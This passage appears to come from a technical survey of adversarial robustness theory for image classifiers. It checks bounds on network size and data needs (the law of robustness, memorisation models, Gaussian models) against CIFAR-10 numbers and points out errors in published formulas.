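Suppose d = 3,072, k = 30 and 2s = 16/255, the smallest class distance that still permits robustness at a radius of 8/255. Then 2s√(d/k) is about 0.63, and raising it to the power −15 gives a lower bound of about 900 parameters, ignoring constants. Any network in use has at least that many.

The result is also sensitive to the inputs. It rises to about 156,000 with k = 40 and falls below 1 with k = 10. The bound is nontrivial only if 2s is less than √(k/d), which is about 0.1 for k = 30. With the measured distance of 0.212, the bound is vacuous for all three values of k.

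The upper bound is no more informative. With k = 30, the measured distance, a radius of 8/255 and all constants set to 1, it is around 10^692. The network size needed for images could therefore be anywhere from trivial to impossibly large. The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the manifold, which attacks such as PGD do not. The lower bound allows classes that are hard to separate even without an attacker, so it does not show that robustness is what makes the task hard.

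### Too few parameters or too few images?

The exponential lower bound is a worst-case result. It shows that for at least one labelling of the grid, no network below a certain size can classify the points robustly. In most labellings of such a grid, the labels of neighbouring points are unrelated, whereas similar images usually show similar things. Nobody has shown that the classes of CIFAR-10 resemble the construction.

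The bound also cannot explain why robust test error rises late in training, because the number of parameters stays the same throughout. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the architecture could represent the better classifier, but training moved away from it.

Expressivity could still account for the gap. On the grid data, a network with about nd parameters can fit the training set robustly and may use the linear rule everywhere else. Such a network would have low clean error and high robust test error, much as in experiments. Li and Li develop this combination into a theory.

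But a lack of data would produce the same gap. Suppose the labels of the grid are random and the learner has seen n of the K^(d−1) points. Once the attacker has erased the shift at an unseen point, nothing in the training set indicates the label there, so the learner is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected robust error is at least

(1 − n/K^(d−1))/2.

With K = 4, d = 11 and 50,000 training examples, this error is about 48%, even though the lower bound on network size is only about 10 parameters. A network of unlimited size would do no better. In 3,072 dimensions, the error is 50% for any training set that could exist. The construction therefore cannot show whether a network fails because it is too small or because it had too few training examples.

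*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about data alone. In some settings, any learner needs exponentially many examples to be robust. Exponentially many are also enough whenever a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. The proof uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. If that example is within half the distance that the perturbation would have to cover, the attacker cannot change the answer. With enough examples, nearly every test point has such a neighbour.

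### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke relate network size to how smoothly a function can fit noisy training data, without considering new images. Here, the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) of a function f is the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input. It is a natural measure of robustness because an attacker with radius ε can change the output by at most ε·Lip(f).

Let the labels y lie between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of y given x. If the true labels are ±1, flipping 10% of them at random gives a σ² of 0.36. No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a function whose training error is below σ² has fitted some of the noise.

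Bubeck and Sellke prove that if a function from a class with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − m, for some m > 0, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ (m/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

A fit whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d therefore needs about nd parameters, which is d times the number of equations it must satisfy.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. For inputs of length about 1, it means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays much further than L/√d from its mean. Formally, for some constant c,

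P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−dr²/(2cL²)) for every r ≥ 0.

Points drawn uniformly from a sphere have this property, as do suitably scaled Gaussian points.

Suppose now that the labels are random signs and f must match them exactly. The mean of f is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so f takes one of these two values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n examples carry that label, and f fits them all with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If the class contains N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

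N·exp(−nd/L²).

Up to logarithmic factors, a class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite class with log N of order p. A fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Ignoring constants, for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, a network with 50,000 parameters could fit noise only if its Lipschitz constant were at least 55. The minimum falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

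The bound on the parameters' size is essential. Without it, a single real-valued parameter could encode a whole list of functions in its digits, and would be enough to fit anything smoothly.

### How far does the law reach?

Bubeck and Sellke tentatively apply the law to real data by replacing d with an effective dimension. For MNIST they predict between one and ten million parameters, which roughly overlaps with the sizes at which networks became robust in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet because networks were too small.

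The ImageNet estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. With the measured value of about 40 and 14 million images, nd is only about 560 million, within the range of networks that already existed. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the measured dimension may not be the right one, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The law's prediction for ImageNet can therefore change by a factor of about fifty depending on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

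The result also depends on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails, such as the two-sided exponential's. The original rate still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. Networks with many more parameters than examples violate that condition, and for them the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only of order n√d/p. Peter constructs data for which this weaker bound is accurate when p is far above n. A smooth fit may then need only about n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million.

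Dropping the assumption altogether weakens the lower bound even more. For arbitrary bounded inputs, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves one lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, and another of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004.

The law gives a network size that is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Peter cites an analysis in which random-feature models, networks where only the last layer is trained, remain non-robust at every size.

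### A smooth fit can still fail on new images

Even where the law holds, it concerns the clean training error and the Lipschitz constant, not robust test error, which measures whether predictions near new images are correct. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these quantities a "fantastic open problem".

Their own example of an efficient smooth fit shows how far apart they can be. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least distance 1 from one another. Place a smooth bump on each training point, with height yᵢ at the centre and zero beyond distance 1:

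f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖).

This function needs only n(d + 1) numbers, fits every label and has a moderate Lipschitz constant, so it is robust on the training set. But a new point is also almost always at least distance 1 from every training point, so f(x) = 0 there and the function can't predict its label.

The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole input space, so a steep slope in a region that contains no data can make it very large without affecting robust test error.

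*Does Order Matter* proves one connection. Moving an input by at most ε changes the output of f by at most Lε, where L is its Lipschitz constant. If the clean training error is at most σ² − m, the robust training loss is therefore at most (√(σ² − m) + Lε)². The robust test loss is at least the clean test loss, which is at least σ². Subtracting gives

robust gap ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − m) + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.36 and a perfect fit of the training labels, the right side is 0.36 − L²ε², so a smooth function that fits noise has a robust generalization gap. This lower bound is largest at ε = 0, where it is the ordinary gap from fitting noise, and it shrinks as ε grows, whereas in experiments the gap increases with ε. The inequality therefore shows that overfitting to noise carries over to the robust loss, but it doesn't explain why the gap grows under stronger attacks.

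The paper then uses the gap to derive lower bounds on L. For the class of all bounded L-Lipschitz functions, the bound is still of order n^(1/d), as it is without an attacker. For functions with small robust test loss, the bound depends on ε, but it holds only if m exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d). Even with the unknown constant set to 1 and m = 0.5, the condition would require more than 4^d examples, or about 10^1850 for CIFAR-10. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the link between network size and robust test error remains unproved.

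Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law does not apply to a network whose training is stopped early, when its error reaches the noise level, because the network has not fitted any noise. They regard the results of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. The comparison is suggestive, but the law implies only that fitting more of the noise requires a larger network or a less smooth function, not that test error rises when training continues past the noise level.

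### Overfitted networks that generalize

Shi and colleagues ask whether a network can fit its training set perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data. They prove that infinitely many such networks exist, under four main conditions:

- The classes are at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm.
- The inputs have a density that is not too uneven, so no small region contains a large share of the data.
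- The radius ε is less than one sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs.
- The probability of the label + given x is a smooth function of x, and it is never within ζ of 1/2.

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8 pixel levels might narrowly satisfy the third condition, since one sixth of 0.212 is about 9 pixel levels. But the condition also covers pairs of images from the same class, which may be closer together.

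The construction starts with a network that approximates the true label probabilities well. It then adds a cube-shaped bump around each training input, covering every point the attacker can reach from that input. Throughout that region, the bump replaces the network's output with the training label, even if the label is wrong. The resulting network fits the training set perfectly under attack and agrees with the original network almost everywhere else.

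A mislabeled training example can cause errors only on test inputs within about 2ε of it, because the attacker has to move the input into the bump around that example. The excess robust error over the best possible classifier is therefore of order n(4ε)^d, the total volume of n cubes with side 4ε. The excess clean error is of order n(2ε)^d, because without an attacker only inputs already inside the bumps are affected.

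Shi and colleagues conclude from a matching lower bound that a robust generalization gap is inevitable when the labels are noisy. But for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, n(4ε)^d is about 10^−2764, so this gap exists mathematically but does not explain the 50-point gaps of trained networks.

The required number of parameters is of order ζ^(−d/j)·log(1/ζ) + n, where the label probability has j derivatives. For ζ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the factor ζ^(−d/j) is 10^3072 if j = 1 and 10^8 if j = 384. The exponential growth in d disappears only if the target is so smooth that its number of derivatives is comparable to the input dimension d. The term n is also correct only for constant d. Each bump uses 4d hidden units, so n bumps need on the order of nd parameters, as in the construction of Li and colleagues.

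The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Li and colleagues place their data on isolated grid points with arbitrary labels, while Shi and colleagues require spread-out data and labels that follow a smooth rule. Neither paper tests which assumption is closer to natural images.

Shi and colleagues prove only that a suitable network exists. Their construction starts from a good approximation of the true label probabilities, which is what training is supposed to find. Adversarial training can end at any network that fits the training set, and on CIFAR-10 it ends at networks that misclassify about half of the test images under attack.

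## Why does accuracy on clean images survive when robust accuracy does not?

Adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack, but only about one in seven without an attack. Li and Li suggest that such a network combines an ordinary classifier that works well on clean images with a memory of the training images that protects only against small changes to those images. They show that this combination needs few extra parameters, and that gradient descent can produce it on simplified data.

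### An ordinary classifier with exceptions

Let c(x) be the score of an ordinary network of moderate size, whose sign predicts the class. Its clean error is low but its robust error is high. Li and Li build a new classifier F that overrides c near the training examples:

F(x) = yᵢ if x is within ε of a training input xᵢ, and F(x) = c(x) otherwise.

If inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the regions around two training examples with different labels never overlap. An attacker who starts at a training example xᵢ cannot leave the region around it, so the robust training error of F is zero.

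The exceptions don't reduce accuracy on clean test images. A new image within ε of a training image xᵢ must belong to the same class as xᵢ, because images of other classes are further away, so the exceptions can only correct c's mistakes.

They also do little good when the attacker targets new images. A perturbed test image can land in the region of a training example only if the original image was within 2ε of that example. It follows that

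robust test error of F ≥ robust test error of c − P(test image within 2ε of a training image).

In high dimensions, the last term is tiny for spread-out data unless the training set is enormous.

On the four grid points from the previous section, with the horizontal line as c, training on the first two points protects only those two. An attacker can still push the other two across the line.

Computing F also takes few parameters. As in the construction of Li and colleagues, a small subnetwork for each training example xᵢ detects whether x is close to xᵢ. Each subnetwork needs only about d parameters, because a ReLU network can approximate each of the d squares in the squared distance to within e using about log(1/e) parameters. A small multiplication network then adds yᵢ − c(x) to c(x) wherever the detector is on. The exceptions therefore need about nd parameters in total, or perhaps fewer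 at the very small radii where Kim and colleagues found that robust fitting takes fewer parameters.

### Three sizes of classifier

Li and Li compare the number of parameters that three kinds of classifier need:

| Classifier | Clean test error | Robust training error | Robust test error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | low | high | high | polynomial in d |
| Memorising | low | zero | high | polynomial in d, plus about nd |
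| Robust | low | low | low | exponential in d for some data |

They infer that adversarial training may end at a memorising classifier because the network is too small to represent a robust one. But the last row is a worst case, and the comparison does not show which classifier gradient descent finds when the network is large enough to represent either.

F is no more robust on typical new images than the ordinary network c, which an attacker at the usual CIFAR-10 radius can fool almost every time. Real adversarially trained networks do much better, so they must have learned some robustness that carries over to new images.

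### What happens as networks get wider

Li and Li tested the ordering by training networks of different widths. On MNIST they used a small convolutional network, multiplied its width by up to 16, and trained for 100 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). On CIFAR-10 they trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

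| Data and width factor | Clean test | Robust test | Robust training | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1, 4 and 8 (identical results) | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.70 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, 12 | 95.06 | 77.96 | 99.30 | 21.34 |
| MNIST, 16 | 94.85 | 83.43 | 99.50 | 16.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 82.56 | 43.39 | 64.19 | 20.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 84.92 | 43.74 | 79.82 | 36.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 85.83 | 46.25 | 97.37 | 51.12 |
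| CIFAR-10, 10 | 86.05 | 50.08 | 99.57 | 49.49 |

The three smallest MNIST networks predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training makes the same networks accurate on clean images. This fits the first step of the ordering, from ordinary to memorising classifiers. But robust training accuracy jumps so abruptly, from 11.70% to 99.30%, that the smaller networks may have failed because of optimization rather than too few parameters.

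The CIFAR-10 results support the theory better. Between the narrowest and the widest network, robust training accuracy rose by 35 points and robust test accuracy by less than 7. Most of the extra capacity apparently went into fitting the training images, and clean accuracy did not fall. Li and Li conclude that the gap between robust training and test accuracy stays large at first and then gradually shrinks as networks grow. On CIFAR-10, though, the gap more than doubled before shrinking by less than two points, and the figures have no error bars.

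Li and Li also looked for the protected regions directly, by measuring how steeply the loss can change within various distances of the training images. The loss was nearly flat inside the training radius and steep outside it. That alone is weak evidence, because any network trained only against attacks of size ε may lose its robustness beyond ε. Stronger evidence is that, as training went on, the loss within the training radius became flatter around CIFAR-10 training images but steeper around test images.

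Their upper bound on the gap multiplies this steepness by n^(−1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 0.996, so more data hardly tightens the bound.

### A model of the training process

Li and Li use artificial data to study the separate question of whether gradient descent arrives at a memorising classifier. Each input has P patches of k numbers, so d = Pk. One patch, at a random position, contains the signal y·b·v, where y = ±1 is the label, b the signal strength and v a fixed direction of length 1. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at right angles to v. The signal patch stands for something like a cat's whiskers, and the noise patches for the background.

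The network has m filters w₁, …, w_m and applies each of them to every patch. In the main case, its score is the sum of the cubed responses,

f(x) = Σᵣ Σⱼ ⟨wᵣ, x[j]⟩³,

where x[j] is the j-th patch. The network classifies an example correctly if y·f(x) is positive, and this quantity splits into two parts:

y·f(x) = b³U + V.

Here U = Σᵣ ⟨wᵣ, v⟩³ measures how well the network has learned the signal, and V is y times the summed response to the example's noise patches. On new examples, V is small and has a random sign. A large positive V on a training example means the network has memorised that example's noise.

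During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along v. The most harmful change shrinks the signal from b to b − ε, which leaves

y·f(x_adv) = (b − ε)³U + V.

Li and Li set ε so close to b that less than about 1/√k of the signal remains. With k = 100 and a tenth of the signal left, cubing the signal reduces its contribution to a thousandth of its original size.

The training loss is a mixture, (1 − λ) times the clean loss plus λ times the adversarial loss, with λ below 1.

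### Three phases

Let u be the largest response of any filter to v. One gradient step with step size α increases it by

3αu² · [(1 − λ)b³·G + λ(b − ε)³·G_adv],

where G and G_adv are the average values of 1/(1 + exp(y·f)) on the clean and the attacked training examples. Both start near 1/2 and approach zero once the network classifies the examples with a comfortable margin.

In the first phase, u grows faster and faster because of the factor u². Nearly all of this growth comes from the clean examples, where the signal is intact. The phase lasts about 1/(αb³σ₀) steps, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, and ends when u reaches about 1/b. The clean score b³U is then about 1, so the network classifies most clean examples correctly.

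Growth stalls in the second phase because G is now close to zero and the factor (b − ε)³ makes the attacked examples' contribution small. For example, if b = 10 and ε = 9, u = 0.1 gives a clean score of 1 but an attacked score of 0.001. Raising the attacked score to 1 would require a u ten times as large.

The attacked training examples still have a high loss, and in the third phase the network reduces it by memorising their noise. If q is the largest response of any filter to one of an example's noise patches, with the sign that favours the correct label, each step increases q by roughly

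3α(σ²k/n)·q²·G_i,

where G_i is that example's own mixture of the two slopes. This growth also accelerates, but it starts more slowly because each example contributes only 1/n of the average gradient. After about n/(ασ₀σ³k^(3/2)) steps, V is of order 1 on every training example, and the network withstands the training attack on all of them.

The theorem covers a network with a number of filters proportional to n, trained for a number of steps polynomial in k. With high probability, U is then of order 1/b³ and V is of order 1 on every training example. As k grows, clean test error and robust training error go to zero, while robust test error is at least 1/2 minus a vanishing term.

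Clean accuracy survives because new examples contain the full signal and their noise hardly resembles the noise the model memorised. An attack removes almost all of the signal, so the model's random response to the new noise decides the prediction. Memorisation is harmless without an attacker, much as in benign overfitting, but it does not protect new examples from attack.

The theorem covers only the end of training. It does not show that robust test error was ever lower, so it explains the robust generalization gap but not why that error rises late in training.

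### The synthetic experiment

Li and Li checked the theory on n = 20 training examples, each with one signal patch and one noise patch of k = 100 numbers. They set b = 10, σ = 1 and λ = 0.9, and trained ten filters for 100 steps of size 0.1. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training set, both with and without an attack. On new examples, it reached 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% under attack. Signal learning and memorisation went through the three phases in the predicted order.

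The attack radius ε in this experiment was 10, equal to the signal strength b, whereas the theorem assumes a slightly smaller radius. When ε = b, an attacker can erase the signal completely, leaving nothing in a new example to indicate its label. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust test accuracy on average, so the 17.5% should be compared with 50%.

The measured robust accuracy is also much lower than the theory's attack would explain. That attack erases the signal, which should leave the network right about half the time. Li and Li say they measured robustness with standard PGD, but they don't say whether this attack could also change the noise patch.

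The high clean accuracy depends on the clean part of the loss. With ε = b, the attacked training examples contain no signal, so the network can only have learned the signal from the clean examples, which make up a tenth of the loss. The theorem also depends on the clean term, because its proof requires λ < 1. Standard adversarial training has λ = 1, and so no clean term, but it still produces classifiers that are accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacked CIFAR-10 images must therefore still contain much of what identifies the class.

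The small training set matters too. With the experiment's settings but ε = 9, the growth formulas above suggest that the network would memorise the noise in about 10 steps, before it learned enough signal to withstand the attack, which would take about 40. With 200 examples instead of 20, memorisation would take about 80 steps, so the network would probably become robust before it memorised much. This rough calculation suggests that the outcome with 20 examples need not hold for larger training sets when some signal survives the attack.

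### What if the attacker could change the noise?

Restricting the attack to the signal makes the proof much easier, but it changes which classifiers are robust. A single filter pointing along v is robust to the restricted attack, because the attacked signal keeps its sign and the filter does not respond to the noise. The network in the theorem is large enough to represent this solution, but training does not produce it. The gap here therefore comes from the training process rather than from the exponential network size that robust classifiers can require.

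If the attacker could change all patches within the same ℓ2 radius, no classifier would be robust. Take a positive example with its signal in the first patch and a negative one with its signal in the second, and let all their other patches agree. Half the distance between them is typically

√((b² + σ²k)/2),

which is about 0.71b when the noise is weak compared with the signal. An attacker with a radius close to b could move both examples to the same point, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. Since every example has such a partner, the robust test error of every classifier would be at least about 50%. Many pairs in the training set would collide as well, so the network could not reach zero robust training error either.

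A realistic version of the model therefore needs a smaller radius as well as a less restricted attack, and a smaller radius leaves more of the signal intact. If half the signal remains, the attacked score is an eighth of the clean score, and u only has to double to make up for the attack. The second phase would then be short, and the network might never need to memorise noise.

CIFAR-10 may be closer to this case, since the usual radius is less than a third of what an attacker would need to make images from different classes identical. But pixel distance is only a rough guide, because the features a network relies on may be much weaker than the full difference between two images.

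### Weaker attacks and examples that resist learning

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied a related model with a less restricted attack and reached the opposite conclusion. Each image in their model has a few patches with a strong, robust feature, many patches with a weak, non-robust one, and noise in every patch. The attack follows the gradient in all patches, with a radius about as large as the weak features.

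Suppose one patch has strength 10 and 5,000 patches have strength 1. With cubed responses, the strong patch contributes 1,000 and the weak patches contribute 5,000 in total, so standard training mainly learns the weak feature. An attack of size 1 reduces the strong patch's contribution to 9³ = 729 and the weak patches' contribution to zero. Adversarial training then suppresses the weak feature and strengthens the robust feature in the strong patch. Whether adversarial training learns robust features or memorises depends on how much robust signal remains after the attack.

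*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* keeps the patches and cubed responses but assumes an attack that does not erase the signal. If the network can learn the signal in every training example, adversarial training brings robust test error to zero. But if a few examples carry their signal in a direction the network cannot use, their loss stays high after the network has learned the ordinary signal, so it memorises their noise. Robust error on new, ordinary examples then rises to at least about 1/2.

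The attack on new examples differs in this model. At test time the attacker can change every patch, and it adds patterns to the noise patches to trigger the memorised responses with the wrong sign. This model also comes closer to explaining robust overfitting in the strict sense, because the network learns the signal first and loses its robustness later.

Training attacks still leave the noise unchanged, which matters for the result. In the paper's simulation, the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.4 and the ℓ∞ radius is ε = 0.5. When a filter is aligned with a memorised noise patch, each coordinate contributes σ² = 0.16 on average. An attacker who could change the noise would reduce this by about 0.8·εσ = 0.16, cancelling almost the whole response, so this simple kind of memorisation would no longer reduce the training loss. The network might still find other patterns to memorise, such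 as the few largest noise values.

The theory also requires k to be at least of order n², so that the noise in different examples hardly overlaps. For 50,000 images, each patch would need about 2.5 billion numbers. The simulation, with n = 200 and k = 100, is also far from meeting this condition, but its robust test accuracy still collapses as predicted when the share of unlearnable examples grows.

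The paper's experiments on real images do not depend on these assumptions. They used 60 small residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with six methods and each evaluated at its most robust epoch. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images. When the labels of these images were shuffled and training was repeated, the network still fitted almost all of them under attack, and robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of easy images did far more damage.

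This is good evidence that the network memorises the hard images instead of learning anything useful from them. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise finds that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the radius grows.

Clean accuracy hardly depends on whether a network overfits in this way. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also trained networks to imitate the predictions of a robust teacher network, using five methods. With a teacher that was confident about the hard images, robust test accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak and ended at 42.5%. With one that was uncertain about them, it fell by 0.5 points and ended at 55.0%. Final clean accuracy was almost the same, at 84.3% and 85.1%. The two teachers also differed in other ways, so the comparison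 does not isolate the effect of memorisation, but it shows that robust accuracy can fall substantially with little effect on clean accuracy.

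## How much data does robustness need in Gaussian models?

On the grid data of Li and colleagues, having too few training examples produced the same robust generalization gap as having too few parameters. Gaussian models separate the two causes because their best classifier is linear, with one weight per input value, so network size never limits performance.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The mean vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates typically have size 1. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough for a clean error below 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed radius ε, the number of examples needed for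 a robust error below 1% grows roughly as √d.

### Where the √d comes from

The learner averages its n examples into a weight vector w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and classifies a new input by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Each weight is the true mean plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n. A new positive example has an average score of about d, which the estimation errors hardly change because their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

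An attacker can undo this cancellation. Lowering the input where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative reduces the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. When estimation errors dominate, an absolute weight averages about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack costs about 0.8εdσ/√n. This is less than d only if

n > 0.64ε²σ².

With σ = c·d^(1/4), the right side becomes 0.64c²ε²√d.

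The √d is therefore the noise variance, which Schmidt and colleagues set about as high as it can be while one example is still enough to learn from. If σ stayed at 1 as the dimension grew, one example would be enough to learn a classifier robust to ε = 0.5 in any large dimension.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) derives the √d in a similar way, splitting the attack's effect into a part that acts on θ* and a part that acts on the estimation errors. It gives the first part as ε√d, but that part can reach εd, so ε must also stay well below 1.

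The table shows the results for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with c = 0.6 (so σ ≈ 4.5) and every coordinate of θ* equal to ±1. Errors are in per cent.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 41 | 99 |
| 5 | below 0.01 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 10 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 1.6 |

The classifier withstands the same attacks on its own training examples because each one contributed to the weights. With five examples, a training example has an average score of about 5d, and an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers it by only 0.9d. Robust training error is therefore practically zero while robust test error is 28%, so the model has a large robust generalization gap even though a linear classifier could be robust.

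### A lower bound for every learner

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound that covers every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, since averaging might simply be a poor method. They draw θ* from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* is some vector z. Given only those examples, the predicted distribution of new positive examples is centered at z and that of new negative ones at −z, with the same spread.

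If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because the same perturbation for each class works against every classifier.

Each coordinate of z has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as big. The attack therefore works as long as n is below roughly

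ε²σ²/(2 log d).

This bound matches the requirement for averaging except for a factor of order log d, which matters at realistic sizes. In the example above with ε = 0.5, the bound is about 0.3 examples, so it rules out nothing. With the same c and ε, the dimension would have to reach about 60,000 before the bound ruled out learning from a single example.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues' second model shows that the extra data requirement can depend on the type of classifier. Each input value is now +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a low clean error.

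A linear classifier needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to be robust. This bound applies only to radii below 3τ, where ε²d is at most of order √d, so it is less severe than it looks next to the Gaussian bound. Beyond 3τ, no linear classifier has a low robust error, however much data it learns from. With τ = d^(−1/4) and d = 3,072, 3τ is about 0.4.

The classifier can remove this problem with a non-linear step that replaces every input value with its sign. An attacker with a radius of 0.9 can lower a +1 to 0.1, but the sign is still +1, so this step restores the original input exactly. The weights learned from one example then give a robust error below 1% for every ε below 1. In the Gaussian model, no such step can help, because the lower bound also covers non-linear classifiers.

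### Experiments with smaller training sets

To see whether images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and recorded the best accuracy over several training radii and, on SVHN, two network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy required considerably more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, because clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

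They also replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. At a radius of 0.1, thresholding combined with standard training came close to the best robust accuracy of the time. The original network could have learned these filters itself, so the change did not add capacity. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

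Schmidt and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The gains Xiao and colleagues got from extra images also suggest this. The subset experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they don't test the √d factor because they vary only the number of images, not their dimension.

### The robust classifier under linear loss

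*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) study how each additional example affects an adversarially trained classifier. They keep the Gaussian classes but use the linear loss −y⟨w, x⟩, which has an exact solution. This loss can fall without limit as the weights grow, so they restrict every weight to between −W and W.

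The worst ℓ∞ attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to the loss of every example. If u is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, adversarial training maximises

Σⱼ (uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|).

Each coordinate can be solved separately. A weight with the same sign as uⱼ earns |uⱼ| − ε per unit of size, and one with the opposite sign always loses. The solution is therefore

- wⱼ = W·sign(uⱼ) if |uⱼ| is greater than ε,
- wⱼ = 0 if |uⱼ| is less than ε.

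Adversarial training keeps a feature only if its estimated mean is larger than the attack.

Chen and colleagues give a different formula, W·sign(uⱼ − ε·sign(uⱼ)), and Min and colleagues reuse it. When |uⱼ| is less than ε, this formula gives a weight of magnitude W with the wrong sign. With uⱼ = 0.3, ε = 0.5 and W = 1, the objective is −0.8 for the wrong sign, −0.2 for the right sign and 0 for zero weight, so the formula gives the worst of the three. The proof correctly shows that a non-zero weight should have the sign of uⱼ, but omits this condition in the final maximisation.

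### When does more data hurt?

Consider one coordinate with mean μ = 1 and noise σ = 1. Its estimate u has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the expected weight, as a share of W, is

P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε).

| Training examples | Expected weight, ε = 0.5 | Expected weight, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.5, more data makes the estimate more likely to exceed the threshold, and the weight approaches its maximum. With ε = 1.2, the estimate exceeds the threshold only by chance, and this happens less often with more data.

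Min and colleagues study the test loss on unperturbed inputs. In this example, that loss is minus the expected weight (taking W = 1), so it falls with more data when ε = 0.5 and rises when ε = 1.2. But the adversarial test loss falls at ε = 1.2, from about 0.115 with one example to 0.032 with 25. An attack larger than the mean can make the two classes indistinguishable, so the learner does best to ignore the feature, and more data leads it to do so.

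Even that depends on whether one measures clean accuracy or linear loss. With 3,072 such coordinates, ε = 1.2 and 25 examples, about 16% of the weights are non-zero, and nearly all of those have the right sign. The classifier would still label clean inputs almost perfectly, although its linear loss is much worse than with one example.

Min and colleagues report three regimes. Under weak attacks, more data always lowers the clean test loss. Under attacks somewhat smaller than the mean, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again. Once the attack is as large as the mean, the loss eventually rises and does not fall again. The temporary rise in the middle regime comes from the incorrect formula. The table compares the two solutions for μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9.

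| Training examples | Clean test loss, published formula | Clean test loss, correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| 16 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

With the correct solution, more data helps at every n as long as ε is at most μ. Above μ, it helps up to about

n = (σ²/(2εμ))·log((ε + μ)/(ε − μ))

examples and hurts from then on. For μ = σ = 1 and ε = 1.2, that point is n = 1.

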